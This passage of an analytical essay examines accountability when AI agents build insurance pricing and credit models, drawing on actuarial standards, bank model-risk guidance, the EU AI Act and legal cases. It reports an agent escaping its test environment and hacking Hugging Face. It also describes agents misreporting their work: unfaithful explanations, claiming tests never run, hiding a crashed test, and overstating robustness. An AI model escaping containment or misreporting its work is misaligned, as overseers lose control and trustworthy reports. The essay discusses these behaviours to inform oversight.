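One might also reply that we hold an autopilot's makers and users responsible, not the autopilot itself, and that we could do the same with agents. DeBardeleben agrees with most of this, but he argues that although liability gives a company a reason to be careful, it affects what the agent does only if the company responds by putting controls in place before the agent acts.

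He illustrates the point with an incident from July 2026, in which an agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions. No person had directed each one, and some people said the software had gone rogue. DeBardeleben objects that the agent was still pursuing the objective it was given. OpenAI had instructed it to attempt advanced hacking, made it less likely to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. People made all of those decisions, much as people at the insurer wrote the brief and set the three-hour limit.

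### Meaningful human control

If responsibility has to rest with people, they need enough control over the agent to deserve it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to say how much is enough. They focus mainly on autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that humans should keep "meaningful" control over these weapons, but lacked a detailed theory of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that simply having a person in the loop is not enough, because that person may lack the information or the options to influence what matters.

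Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and that they have taken on as their own. They extend this process to include machines and derive two conditions. A system must meet both to be under meaningful human control.

The first is *tracking*. The system must respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, so that its behaviour would change to match if these were different. The philosophers give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without fail. It was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

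The same test applies to the postcode feature: would the agent have reported a coefficient near zero if drivers in those districts had been no riskier than anyone else? It had found weak effects and kept searching, so it might well have reported a strong effect anyway. Its result seems to have depended more on the pricing manager's remark than on the drivers' actual risk. If so, the model fails the tracking condition.

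The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. She need not be in control at the moment of harm. For example, a drunk driver is responsible for a crash he could no longer avoid, because he chose to drink beforehand.

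Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this condition can fail without any bad intentions. A weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders know they will answer for it but overestimate what the weapon can do. As a result, no one both understands the weapon's limits and knows they are responsible for its use. The insurer has much the same problem. The vendor's engineers may know that an agent can drift toward the results expected in its brief, but they leave premiums to the insurer. The actuary knows that her name is on the model, but she takes a tidy log as evidence that the agent's search was neutral.

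Training and more time would help the actuary more than a stricter legal duty, because she could be under such a duty and still not know how the agent behaves. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users must check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make this check unduly difficult. A vendor whose agent kept no record of discarded specifications would not meet the designer's obligation.

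The account is less helpful about where to draw the line. Its tracing condition requires only that somebody be "in the position to understand" the system, and it sets no threshold that would settle a dispute over whether somebody was. The insurer could say that the actuary was in that position because she had the log, and she would reply that three minutes per judgement point is not enough to understand anything.

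### Blame and the nearest human

When an automated system fails, someone is likely to be blamed, whether or not they deserve it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how this can be a person who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology.

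One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators misread the situation and shut off the backup pumps, which made things worse. But the control room gave them no direct reading of the water level, and managers had ignored earlier trouble with the filters that set off the accident. Less than two weeks later, a Los Angeles Times headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

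Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and control passed suddenly to the pilots. Two of them had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and was replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced them on that aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots. US aviation rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flight is automated.

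Elish mentions a smaller example that is closer to the actuary's case. In 2015, Tesla proposed that a driver would have to "sign off" on a self-driving car's lane change by clicking the turn signal. The driver would do very little but remain responsible for the manoeuvre.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that by the time these accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians' only sign of the malfunction was patients' reports of pain.

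The postcode overcharge partly resembles both kinds of case. It would emerge slowly, leaving time for a proper investigation. But the investigators would find no software fault, because the formula calculated every premium correctly and the agent completed its task. The most visible failure was in the review, which the actuary signed.

Elish is writing about perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not about legal liability, and a few famous accidents can't show how common the pattern is. Unlike the Air France pilots, the actuary could have refused to sign. Some of the blame is fairly hers if the insurer would then have given her more time, but she is much closer to a crumple zone if it would have passed the model to a colleague more willing to sign.

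### Who pays

The drivers don't have to wait for agreement about blame to ask for their money back. A Canadian case shows what can happen when a company tries to avoid responsibility for its software. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot suggested that customers could apply for the bereavement fare retroactively, but employees later said the airline did not allow this. Rivers (2024) decided the dispute, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, as a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

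Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. ("Agents" here has its older legal meaning of people who act on another's behalf.) *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email discussion among lawyers (Daly, Allan and Low, 2024), reproduces the tribunal's response. Rivers wrote for the tribunal that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission".

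The tribunal found for Moffatt. According to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*, the tribunal held that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded $650.88 for negligent misrepresentation, essentially the difference between the bereavement fare and the price Moffatt had paid.

The decision has limited authority because, as Business Law Today notes, it did not come from a court. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental development of earlier law on people's liability for their pre-programmed tools. Still, the decision suggests that the insurer could not avoid responsibility by telling its customers that the agent chose the postcode feature.

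The overcharged drivers would face difficulties that Moffatt did not. The chatbot gave Moffatt a false statement, while the drivers only received a price, so they would probably need a different legal basis for their claim. The tribunal also found that Air Canada had been careless, which leaves open whether a careful company would have had to pay. The drivers' loss would be harder to calculate than Moffatt's, which was the difference between two known fares. Theirs depends on what a sound model would have charged, and the 10% figure behind the $750,000 is an estimate from one year of claims.

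How the insurer and the vendor should divide the cost is a separate question, which will depend largely on their contract. The actuary may still have to account for the model to her employer, her profession or a regulator, but none of this makes her liable to the drivers.

### Who explains

An explanation counts as accountability only if somebody can act on it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes accountability in terms of a forum that can question the responsible party, judge the answer and require a correction or some other consequence. A log can be evidence for that forum but cannot replace it. An agent's own account of its choices cannot replace it either, because no forum can penalise the agent if the account is false.

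At the insurer, several people would have to contribute to the explanation. The actuary can say why she accepted the postcode feature, but only the analyst can say why the remark was in the brief, and only the executive can say why the review had to fit into three hours. Perhaps only the vendor can explain why the agent kept searching. If the forum hears only from the actuary, it will learn about the review but very little about the search that produced the coefficient. Some laws partly address this by placing duties on the firm itself.

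The drivers may not have a forum at all. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents for ways to keep the agents in check. Monitoring records were clearly visible in 37, but a way for users or affected people to challenge an action was clearly visible in only one. The figures don't show how companies behave in practice, because the researchers deliberately chose detailed sources and could not count unpublished procedures. But an unpublished complaints procedure would be of little use to a driver who has paid $700.

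## What does a professional promise by signing?

Motorists can't check the model behind their premium, and an insurance supervisor has time to examine only a few models closely. Both depend on a qualified person to vouch for the work. *Who Signs the Opinion?* finds much the same arrangement in countries with quite different insurance laws, and divides it into three parts: a named person, a defined opinion and a personal sanction.

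### A name, an opinion and a sanction

The *named person* is one human being, however many people did the work. In the United States, an insurer's appointed actuary signs an annual opinion on its reserves. In Switzerland, the equivalent is the responsible actuary, who answers personally to the supervisor. In Ghana, the insurance regulator must approve the actuary an insurer appoints. According to the preprint, the law in each of these places names a person rather than a process. The European Union fits this pattern less well because its Solvency II directive requires insurers to maintain an "actuarial function", which can be a team.

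The *defined opinion* limits what the signer vouches for. An appointed actuary states whether she considers an insurer's reserves a reasonable provision for future claims. She does not certify that the insurer is well run, or that the reserves will match those claims to the dollar. The *sanction* gives other people a reason to believe her. Depending on the country, a signer who had no proper basis for the opinion may face professional discipline, a legal claim or the loss of her licence.

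The law concentrates on reserves partly because mistakes there take so long to surface. According to the preprint, a mispriced policy shows up within a year, but an insurer can hold too little in reserve for a decade before anyone notices. Many pricing models need no statutory opinion, so the motor actuary may be signing under her employer's rules, though her profession's standards still apply.

A professional's signature doesn't relieve the insurer of ultimate responsibility. In *Leveraging Actuarial Guardianship for AI Governance*, Nibbelin reports that North Dakota's insurance commissioner, Jon Godfread, told a 2026 seminar that the company and its board are ultimately responsible for a decision.

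According to the preprint, the signer promises that she has either done the work or reviewed it well enough to adopt its judgements as her own. If she has done neither, she breaks the promise even if the model turns out fine. She does not promise that the model is right, so a careful actuary can keep the promise and still sign a model that overcharges people.

### What the international standard requires

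The International Actuarial Association's *International Standard of Actuarial Practice 1* (2018), or ISAP 1, sets out general practice for actuaries. National bodies adopt or adapt it for their members, since it binds nobody directly, and the New Zealand Society of Actuaries' *PS90 General Actuarial Practice* (2025) is one such version. Most of its duties use the word "should". An actuary may depart from a "should" if following it would give an inappropriate or misleading result, but must disclose the departure and the reason for it.

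The rule on reliance lets an actuary use information that another party prepared, including data, other professionals' opinions and supporting analyses. She may disclaim responsibility for that information if she identifies the other party, describes how far she relied on them and looks for evident shortcomings. But the rule expressly excludes assumptions and methodology. *Who Signs the Opinion?* describes it as permission to rely on "the work of others", which could be read to include them. Most of the 60 judgement points in the motor model concern assumptions or methodology, so the actuary can't disclaim responsibility for those by writing that she relied on the agent.

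Under ISAP 1, she has two honest ways to deal with the agent's choices. She can support them, in which case she should treat them as she would her own by considering whether each one is appropriate, addressing how sensitive the method is to changes in the key assumptions, and reviewing the results for reasonableness. Or she can report that another party prescribed a choice and that she does not support it. One permitted reason is that she could not judge the choice without substantial work beyond her assignment. She should then name the party and explain why that party made the choice instead of her. An agent is not obviously a "party" in this sense, so she would presumably name the insurer.

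If an actuary's report doesn't state who set an assumption, the standard treats the assumption as hers. So if she lists 12 features without explaining how they were selected, she is responsible for all 12.

The actuary has separate duties for models, whoever built them. She should understand the model, its limitations and how people will use its results. She should also be satisfied that somebody has validated it. Validation includes checking that the model fits its purpose, that it meets its specification, and that someone can reproduce the results or explain any differences. The validators should not be the model's developers, unless requiring separate people would be out of proportion to the risk. The actuary should also disclose any changes to the data. The standard gives discarding outliers as an example, so her report should disclose that the agent dropped 3% of the records.

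The three-hour limit is a problem under this standard even before the actuary opens the log, because when she accepts an assignment she should have reasonable assurance that she will get the time, resources and access the work needs. The insurer could cite the standard's principle of proportionality, under which nobody has to do more work than the decision deserves. That would be a good argument for a short review of a small internal estimate, but it is a poor one when the model sets thousands of premiums.

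### The American and British rules

In 2019 the US Actuarial Standards Board adopted Standard of Practice No. 56, on modelling, which deals directly with models that other people built. If an actuary has little ability to obtain information about such a model or to understand how it works, she should disclose how far she relied on it. She should still try to learn what the developer built it for, how it operates in general, what its results are most sensitive to, and where it is weak. This provision suits a vendor's hurricane model whose code is secret. It protects the motor actuary less, because she could read every coefficient and every log entry if she had the time.

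Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12, on risk classification, applies to the postcode feature. Under its 2005 text, an actuary should choose characteristics that are related to expected outcomes such as claim costs. A correlation is enough, without proof of cause. Rates are considered equitable when the differences between them reflect material differences in expected cost. Drivers in the affected districts claimed about 10% more often, so the feature is related to expected outcomes as the standard requires, but the 40% surcharge is much harder to defend as equitable.

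Under ASOP No. 41, on communications, an actuary's report should identify who is responsible for each material assumption and method. The actuary is responsible for any that the report leaves unassigned, as she is under ISAP 1.

The UK's Financial Reporting Council issues Technical Actuarial Standard 100 (TAS 100). *Who Signs the Opinion?* summarises it as requiring actuaries to exercise, communicate and document their judgements so that a technically competent reader can understand them. The standard also requires models to be fit for purpose, with enough controls and testing to support that.

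| Duty | ISAP 1 | US standards | TAS 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | The model, its limitations and its intended use | No. 56: main operations, dependencies, sensitivities and known weaknesses | Whether the model suits its purpose, and its limitations |
| Test | Validation, normally by people who did not develop the model | No. 56: testing and checks on output; No. 12: the link between a feature and expected cost | Enough controls and testing for users to rely on the results |
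| Document | Enough for another qualified actuary to assess the judgements | No. 56: the same level of detail, though the duty is only to consider documenting | Enough for a technically competent person to follow the judgements |
| Disclose | Limitations, changes to data, and prescribed methods she does not support | No. 41: who is responsible for each assumption; No. 56: reliance on models she cannot fully examine | Material judgements, assumptions, limitations and uncertainty |

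None of these standards sets a minimum number of hours or the number of discarded specifications a signer should see. A disciplinary panel would have to decide what "understand" and "reasonable" require of someone who signs an agent's work, with no settled practice to guide it.

### Has anyone rewritten the rules for agents?

*Who Signs the Opinion?* stated in July 2026 that, to its author's knowledge, no major actuarial standard-setter had amended its reliance rules to address AI delegates. That still appears to be true in early November, although several bodies have begun revisions.

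The international standard is the furthest along. Martin (2025), in *Exposure Draft of Proposed Revisions to International Standard of Actuarial Practice 1*, listed the growing use of AI among the reasons for a new version. The changes will probably be modest, though, since a planning memo from the International Actuarial Association (2024) described them as likely to be clarifications and expansions not intended to change existing standards of practice. Niittuinperä (2025), in *Matkakertomus 20*, a Finnish delegate's report on the association's November meetings, wrote that members would consider later whether AI required its own standard or further changes, most likely to ISAP 1.

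Martin (2026), in *Proposed Final Draft of Revisions to International Standard of Actuarial Practice 1*, invited final comments by 29 May. The International Actuarial Association's *News Brief* (2026) on that month's council meeting did not mention adoption among the decisions it named, and neither did the association's news items from August to early November. The 2018 text therefore still seems to be in force.

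The Canadian Institute of Actuaries' *Review of the Standards of Practice* (2026), a notice of intent issued in May, announces an amendment specifically about AI. The notice is the first step in the institute's formal process. A separate Canadian review covers bias, and those rules are to take effect by May 2027 at the latest, according to the Insurance Portal's *Actuaries asked to comment on bias considerations*.

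In the United States, the American Academy of Actuaries' *ASB Approves a Third Exposure Draft of a Proposed Revision* (2026) announced a third draft of the revised ASOP No. 41 in March. One of the changes addresses conflicts between general standards and those for particular practice areas, according to the Actuarial Standards Board's *ASB Approves Third Exposure Draft of Proposed Revision of ASOP No. 41*. The Academy's *ASB Annual Report 2025* (2026) announcement identifies no AI project, but it doesn't name the nine standards it lists as in development.

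Otherwise the profession has issued guidance. The UK regulator revised its guidance on applying TAS 100 to AI and machine learning, with examples on topics including model bias, governance and stability, according to FM magazine's *FRC issues AI guidance; IAASB increases commitment to technology*. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Actuarial Professionalism Considerations for Generative AI* states that it is not binding on actuaries. The International Actuarial Association's *Artificial Intelligence Task Force Reference Materials* summarises an October 2026 paper, which emphasises that actuaries remain professionally responsible for work they produce with AI's help and offers questions to consider instead of a compliance checklist. The guidance is consistent about who is responsible but much vaguer about how much checking that person must do.

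### What the rules assume about a delegate

Under ISAP 1, an actuary choosing whom to rely on should consider the other party's qualifications, competence, integrity and objectivity, which are things to look for in a person. *Who Signs the Opinion?* argues that reliance rules rest on three unstated assumptions: that delegates can explain their judgements, make mistakes a reviewer will recognise, and have the same professional duties as the signer. It claims that all three fail, wholly or partly, for an agent.

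Delegating a choice to an agent can weaken the actuary's ability to explain it. If a junior analyst had chosen the postcode grouping, the actuary could ask him why and expect the answer to have something to do with his actual reason. An agent would probably answer more fluently, but its answer is newly generated text, which may not match what led to the choice. The preprint cites *Language Models Don't Always Explain What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023), an experiment that gave language models sample questions in which the correct option was always (A). The models became more likely to answer (A) to new questions, and then wrote plausible explanations that hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Those models are old now, but the preprint also cites a 2025 Anthropic report of a similar mismatch in models that write out long chains of reasoning.

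The preprint concludes that a reviewer should give an agent's explanations no evidential weight. Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026), writing about reserves in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, instead recommend treating generated explanations as hypotheses to investigate. That seems the better rule for the motor model as well, because an explanation that proves nothing can still help the actuary decide what to test. If the agent's report attributes the postcode effect to traffic density, for example, she can add a traffic measure and see whether the effect shrinks.

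People also give false reasons for their choices, sometimes sincerely. But the insurer can rerun an agent without the pricing manager's remark, which it cannot do with an analyst. Ten runs with the remark and ten without would cost about $34 at the prices Miao and colleagues paid. If the postcode effect is consistently larger with the remark, the actuary has learned something that she could not have established by interviewing an analyst. So this assumption does not hold for ordinary conversation with an agent, but rerunning the agent can partly substitute for it if the signer has the time and the right to do so.

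The assumption about familiar mistakes is harder to assess. Actuaries learn to catch arithmetic slips, misapplied methods and optimistic assumptions, since they have made the same mistakes themselves. The preprint describes three less familiar patterns in agents' work. Applied to the motor model, they might look like this:

- The report calls the postcode effect stable from year to year, but the agent never tested individual years.
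- A test for interactions crashed, and the report leaves it out without saying so.
- The summary calls the model "robust" when the results support only "adequate".

In each case, the reader can't detect the problem from the prose. As the preprint rightly points out, clear, well-organised writing is some evidence that a human analyst understood the work, and experienced reviewers use it as a shortcut. It is much weaker evidence about an agent, which can write equally well about a test it never ran.

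However, these patterns come partly from the preprint author's experience of building actuarial AI tools, and the preprint gives no frequencies. People also leave out failed analyses and oversell their results. Agents make some familiar mistakes too. Peng and colleagues found agents that ran a check that failed and then carried on. A reviewer who knows only the familiar errors will miss some of the new ones, but nobody has measured how many.

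The assumption about shared duties fails because, as DeBardeleben argues, an agent has no future to protect. It may be designed to report problems, but then the signer is relying on the vendor's engineering and should want test results, as she would for any other product.

### Actuaries already rely on software

One reply to that comparison with other products is that actuaries have managed with spreadsheets, which have no professional duties. The Actuary's *Actuarial Judgment Elevated* (2026) notes that mainframe computers did not make actuaries obsolete but freed them to ask harder questions. If a signer doesn't need to interview the program that estimates her coefficients, it isn't clear why she should need to interview an agent.

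Hurricane models strengthen the reply because they involve judgement as well as arithmetic. Few actuaries can assess the meteorology in them. In 2000, the US board adopted Standard No. 38 for models outside the actuary's own expertise. Broadly, an actuary may use such a model if she has a basic understanding of it, considers how far experts have reviewed it, and satisfies herself that it is valid and suits the task. These requirements do not depend on the designer's sense of duty. The standard also shows that the profession can write a rule for a new kind of delegate when it sees the need.

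But such reliance works because the product doesn't change between uses. A vendor releases a version of a hurricane model, outside experts examine it, and many insurers compare its results with their own losses. The package that fits a Poisson formula can be checked in the same way, because it will return the same coefficients from the same data tomorrow. An agent, however, makes a new choice each time it groups postcodes. A hundred other insurers might use the same agent successfully, but this would show only that it is often competent, not that this grouping is sound.

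The reply therefore covers only part of the agent's work. The actuary can rely on the fitting code as she always has, and the validation duties in ISAP 1 apply to the finished formula whether a person or an agent designed it. But neither shows her how the agent searched. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Professionalism in the Age of AI* notes that an actuary may not know how a complex model works, what data it was trained on or what biases it has, and that professional requirements have not changed. Vendor software already posed that difficulty. The agent adds another, because each build involves new judgements that nobody else has reviewed.

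### The engineer's seal and the auditor's opinion

Other professions have had to decide how closely a signer must be involved. A licensed engineer in the United States seals plans to show that she had "responsible charge" of them. The model law of NCEES, the national council of licensing boards, defines this as direct control and personal supervision of the work. The engineer doesn't have to draw every line, but she must direct the design as it develops, not just read the finished plans.

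A court may apply this strictly, as one did after two walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City in 1981, killing 114 people. A change to the hanging rods during fabrication had roughly doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections, and nobody at the engineering firm had properly checked them. Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural drawings, argued that by local custom the steel fabricator designed such connections. In *Duncan v. Missouri Board* (1988), a state appeals court rejected that defence and upheld the revocation of Gillum's and his project engineer's Missouri licences. An engineer could give the work to someone else but was still responsible for what the seal covered.

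The motor actuary would not meet this standard, because she directed nothing and saw the model only when it was finished. To meet the standard, she would have had to approve the target, the exclusions and the candidate features as the agent worked, which would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

An auditor's position is close to that of a person who signs off on a model built by agents. Auditors don't prepare the accounts they sign, because they would no longer be independent if they did. They offer "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence that the accounts are free of material error. They get it by collecting their own evidence, such as by asking a bank to confirm a balance or recalculating a sample of entries. US audit standards also require working papers that would let an experienced auditor with no connection to the job see who did each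 piece of work, who reviewed it and when. Auditors who can't get enough evidence can qualify their opinion or decline to give one.

Auditing is good evidence that a person can responsibly sign something she had no part in making. But an auditor who read only the company's explanation of its accounts would not have done an audit, and an actuary who reads only the agent's log and report is in much the same position.

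### A court filing that nobody checked

Courts have already sanctioned lawyers for signing unchecked AI output. When Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in a federal court in New York over an injury from a serving cart, his lawyers filed a document that relied on several nonexistent court decisions. Steven Schwartz, one of the lawyers, had gotten them from ChatGPT. He was not licensed to appear in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing.

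According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's sanctions opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), LoDuca read the filing for style and grammar but did not look up any of the cases it cited, because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. Under the federal rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its claims are warranted to the best of his knowledge, after an inquiry that is reasonable under the circumstances. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to the real judges whose names appeared on the invented decisions.

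Castel wrote that there was nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but that lawyers had to ensure their filings were accurate. The lawyers in this case had signed without checking, and then stood by the decisions after both the airline and the court questioned them. Castel found that they had acted in bad faith, and indicated that an early admission would have made the case look quite different.

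Errors in the actuary's model are harder for outsiders to catch than a made-up court decision, which should worry drivers. Anybody can look up a court decision in a minute or two, and Avianca's lawyers had every reason to do so. The motor insurer has no opponent checking its model. Its customers never see the 99 specifications that the agent discarded, and an inflated postcode effect doesn't look like an error.

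### Weak review and no review

A signature on work that no one has reviewed is false as soon as the signer gives it, even if the work is sound. *Who Signs the Opinion?* argues that nobody can truthfully sign a material opinion on agents' output that no one has reviewed. Regulators can punish such a signature without waiting for harm. In 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission barred the audit firm BF Borgers and its owner from working on public companies' accounts, and imposed penalties of $14 million in total. According to the commission, the firm's staff had copied old working papers and changed the dates, and had recorded planning meetings and reviews that never took place. The commission did not have to show that each client's accounts were wrong.

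Weak review is harder to judge because the test is whether the signer did what a competent colleague would have done in the circumstances, and people rarely ask that until something has gone wrong. A signer who did too little may go years without a bad result, while one who did a reasonable amount may be blamed after a single failure, as the operators Elish describes often were.

LoDuca reviewed the prose of his filing lightly and did not review the cases in it at all. Similarly, in her three hours the actuary gave the 60 logged judgement points a thin review, which a disciplinary panel might or might not accept, and did not review the agent's search. If she signs a plain statement that the model is appropriate, readers will take it to cover both the judgement points and the search.

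She could instead promise less by signing. ISAP 1 lets her disclose that she was unable to judge how the agent selected the postcode feature, much as an auditor can qualify an opinion. Without that disclosure, readers cannot tell from her signature whether the review took three hours or three weeks. The pricing manager would dislike the disclosure, and the executive might decide to pay for a longer review so that the actuary could remove it.

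## What do regulators and AI laws require of the organisation?

Professional standards bind the actuary but not the executive who gave her three hours. Whether anyone can require the insurer to do better depends on where it operates and what the model is for.

Regulators have written most of their model guidance for banks, so the second invented case is a bank. It gives the same kind of agent ten years of loan records and asks for a credit model, which estimates the probability that an applicant will default. The agent fits 100 specifications and reports one. The bank then refuses anyone whose estimated probability is above 8%.

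### What American supervisors ask of banks

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7 in 2011. It was the main American text on model risk management until 17 April 2026, when the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is the covering letter, and the guidance itself is in its attachment, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

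The central idea of both versions is *effective challenge*. Experts should examine a model critically, with enough knowledge to find its faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. A validator who finds a fault in the credit model but can't delay its launch does not provide effective challenge.

Under SR 26-2, good governance also means identifying the individuals responsible for each key activity, from development through validation to monitoring. Validation usually comes before the bank first uses a model, and includes assessing and documenting the main modelling choices, assumptions and data selection. If the bank urgently needs to use a model before validating it, it should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider controls, such as a cap on its use.

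SR 26-2 is milder than the 2011 guidance. In 2011 the agencies warned that model risk management would be ineffective without adequate documentation, and they wanted it detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand the model. SR 26-2 says only that adequate documentation "helps to support" effective management. An opinion piece in American Banker describes the change as a shift in concern from the risk of using bad models to the risk of not using models. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though smaller banks that depend heavily on complex models may also need it.

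SR 26-2 isn't binding either. The agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although in a footnote they reserve the power to act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. If the bank used the agent's credit model without validating it, an examiner would have to show that the bank had broken a law or was being run unsafely, because citing SR 26-2 would not be enough.

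Some American lending law does bind the bank. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, requires a lender to give a refused applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The bank therefore has to know which features led to a refusal, whether a person or an agent chose them.

### An agent outside the guidance, a model inside it

A third footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" but confirms that the guidance applies to traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI. The guidance therefore covers the formula that the bank's agent produces but not the agent itself. The agencies don't discuss this combination, so banks have to interpret the text themselves.

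SR 26-2 defines a model by what it does with data, so the formula seems to fall under the guidance whether a person or an agent built it. If so, a validator should assess the choices in it, including the agent's. Under the guidance, validators should also evaluate "both the quality and extent of developmental evidence", and the possible tests it lists include comparing alternative assumptions. On a strict reading, that evidence includes the 99 discarded specifications, so the validator should see them.

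The bank could argue that the footnote excludes the search because it was the agent's behaviour. The bank would then only test the reported formula on new data and document its features, and the validator would never examine the search, the part of the build that involved the most judgement.

The demanding reading fits the text better. According to the guidance, a developer's judgement influences a model's design, inputs and assumptions, all of which affect its risk. They affect risk just as much when the judgement is an agent's. The footnote also says that banks should use their own risk management to decide how to control tools the guidance does not cover, which is hard to reconcile with ignoring those tools. Still, a bank that chose the narrower reading would at worst be departing from non-binding guidance.

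The section on vendors covers products such as data, parameter values and complete models, which a bank should understand and monitor even if the vendor keeps the code secret. The agent's vendor supplies only the tool that makes the model, so the section doesn't resolve the problem.

Effective challenge also becomes harder. Suppose the validator asks why the model counts a loan as defaulted after 90 days of missed payments rather than 60. A human developer could defend the choice or change it. When an agent builds the model, the analyst the bank named as responsible for development may only have written the brief. He can find out what the agent did and test the alternative, but SR 26-2 assumes a developer has already done that work.

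In November the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap by publishing a framework for its examiners. It covers banks' use of "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI, and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. The framework suggests that controls should depend on the consequences of a failure, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

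The bank's agent is hard to place on that scale. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. The agent writes the formula behind both but is not clearly doing either. It could belong in a high tier because its formula will decide thousands of loan applications, or in a lower one because it has no direct access to customers or their accounts and its work waits for approval.

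The framework is also more tentative than SR 26-2. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that a bank's board and senior management "may" identify accountable executives and give somebody authority to approve a system at important stages. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and a footnote says that "a human" reviewed, edited and approved the content, without naming the person.

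More may follow, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin announced in April that the three agencies would "in the near future" request information about model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents. They do not appear to have done so by the start of December. The FDIC has asked for comments that touch on agentic AI, but that request concerns its examinations of banks' technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

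Examiners are already questioning banks in private, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The sources say all three agencies want to know whether banks can track and audit their agents' decisions. They described questions mainly about cybersecurity, so a bank can't assume that examiners are looking at model-building in the same way.

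### What the EU AI Act asks of the builder

The European Union's AI Act is legally binding and places its heaviest duties on uses it lists as high-risk. Annex III lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect fraud. For insurance, it lists only risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover. It therefore includes the bank's credit model but not the motor insurance model, although both use personal data to sort people by predicted risk.

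A motor insurer in the EU would still have to follow general insurance law. In 2025 the European insurance supervisor, EIOPA, published an opinion on how that law applies to AI systems outside the high-risk list. The opinion covers records, explanations and human oversight.

The credit model must also count as an "AI system". The definition, which Matheson's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) reproduces, requires a system to infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. Gradient-boosted trees easily meet this test. Simpler formulas may not, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition exclude some established uses of linear and logistic regression. Lawyers disagree about how far that exclusion goes. If it covers ordinary credit scorecards, the agent's choice of model type could determine whether the bank has any high-risk duties.

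These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed those for Annex III uses until 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that has an agent rebuild its credit model every year would probably soon lose this exemption.

The Act distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a system or has it developed, from the *deployer*, who uses it. A bank that builds a credit model for its own use is both. As a provider, it must prepare the technical documentation described in Annex IV. In the European Commission's online text, the annex lists the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, the main classification choices, what the system optimises for, and the relevance of its parameters. The list also covers where the data came from and how the provider cleaned them, for example by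 detecting outliers.

This is close to the list of judgement points in the motor model, from the exclusions to the class boundaries. The annex also covers the agent itself, at least on a natural reading. The provider must describe the steps it took to develop the system, including any use of pre-trained systems or other parties' tools, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. An agent that runs on a vendor's language model seems to be such a tool, even if the drafters were thinking of something simpler.

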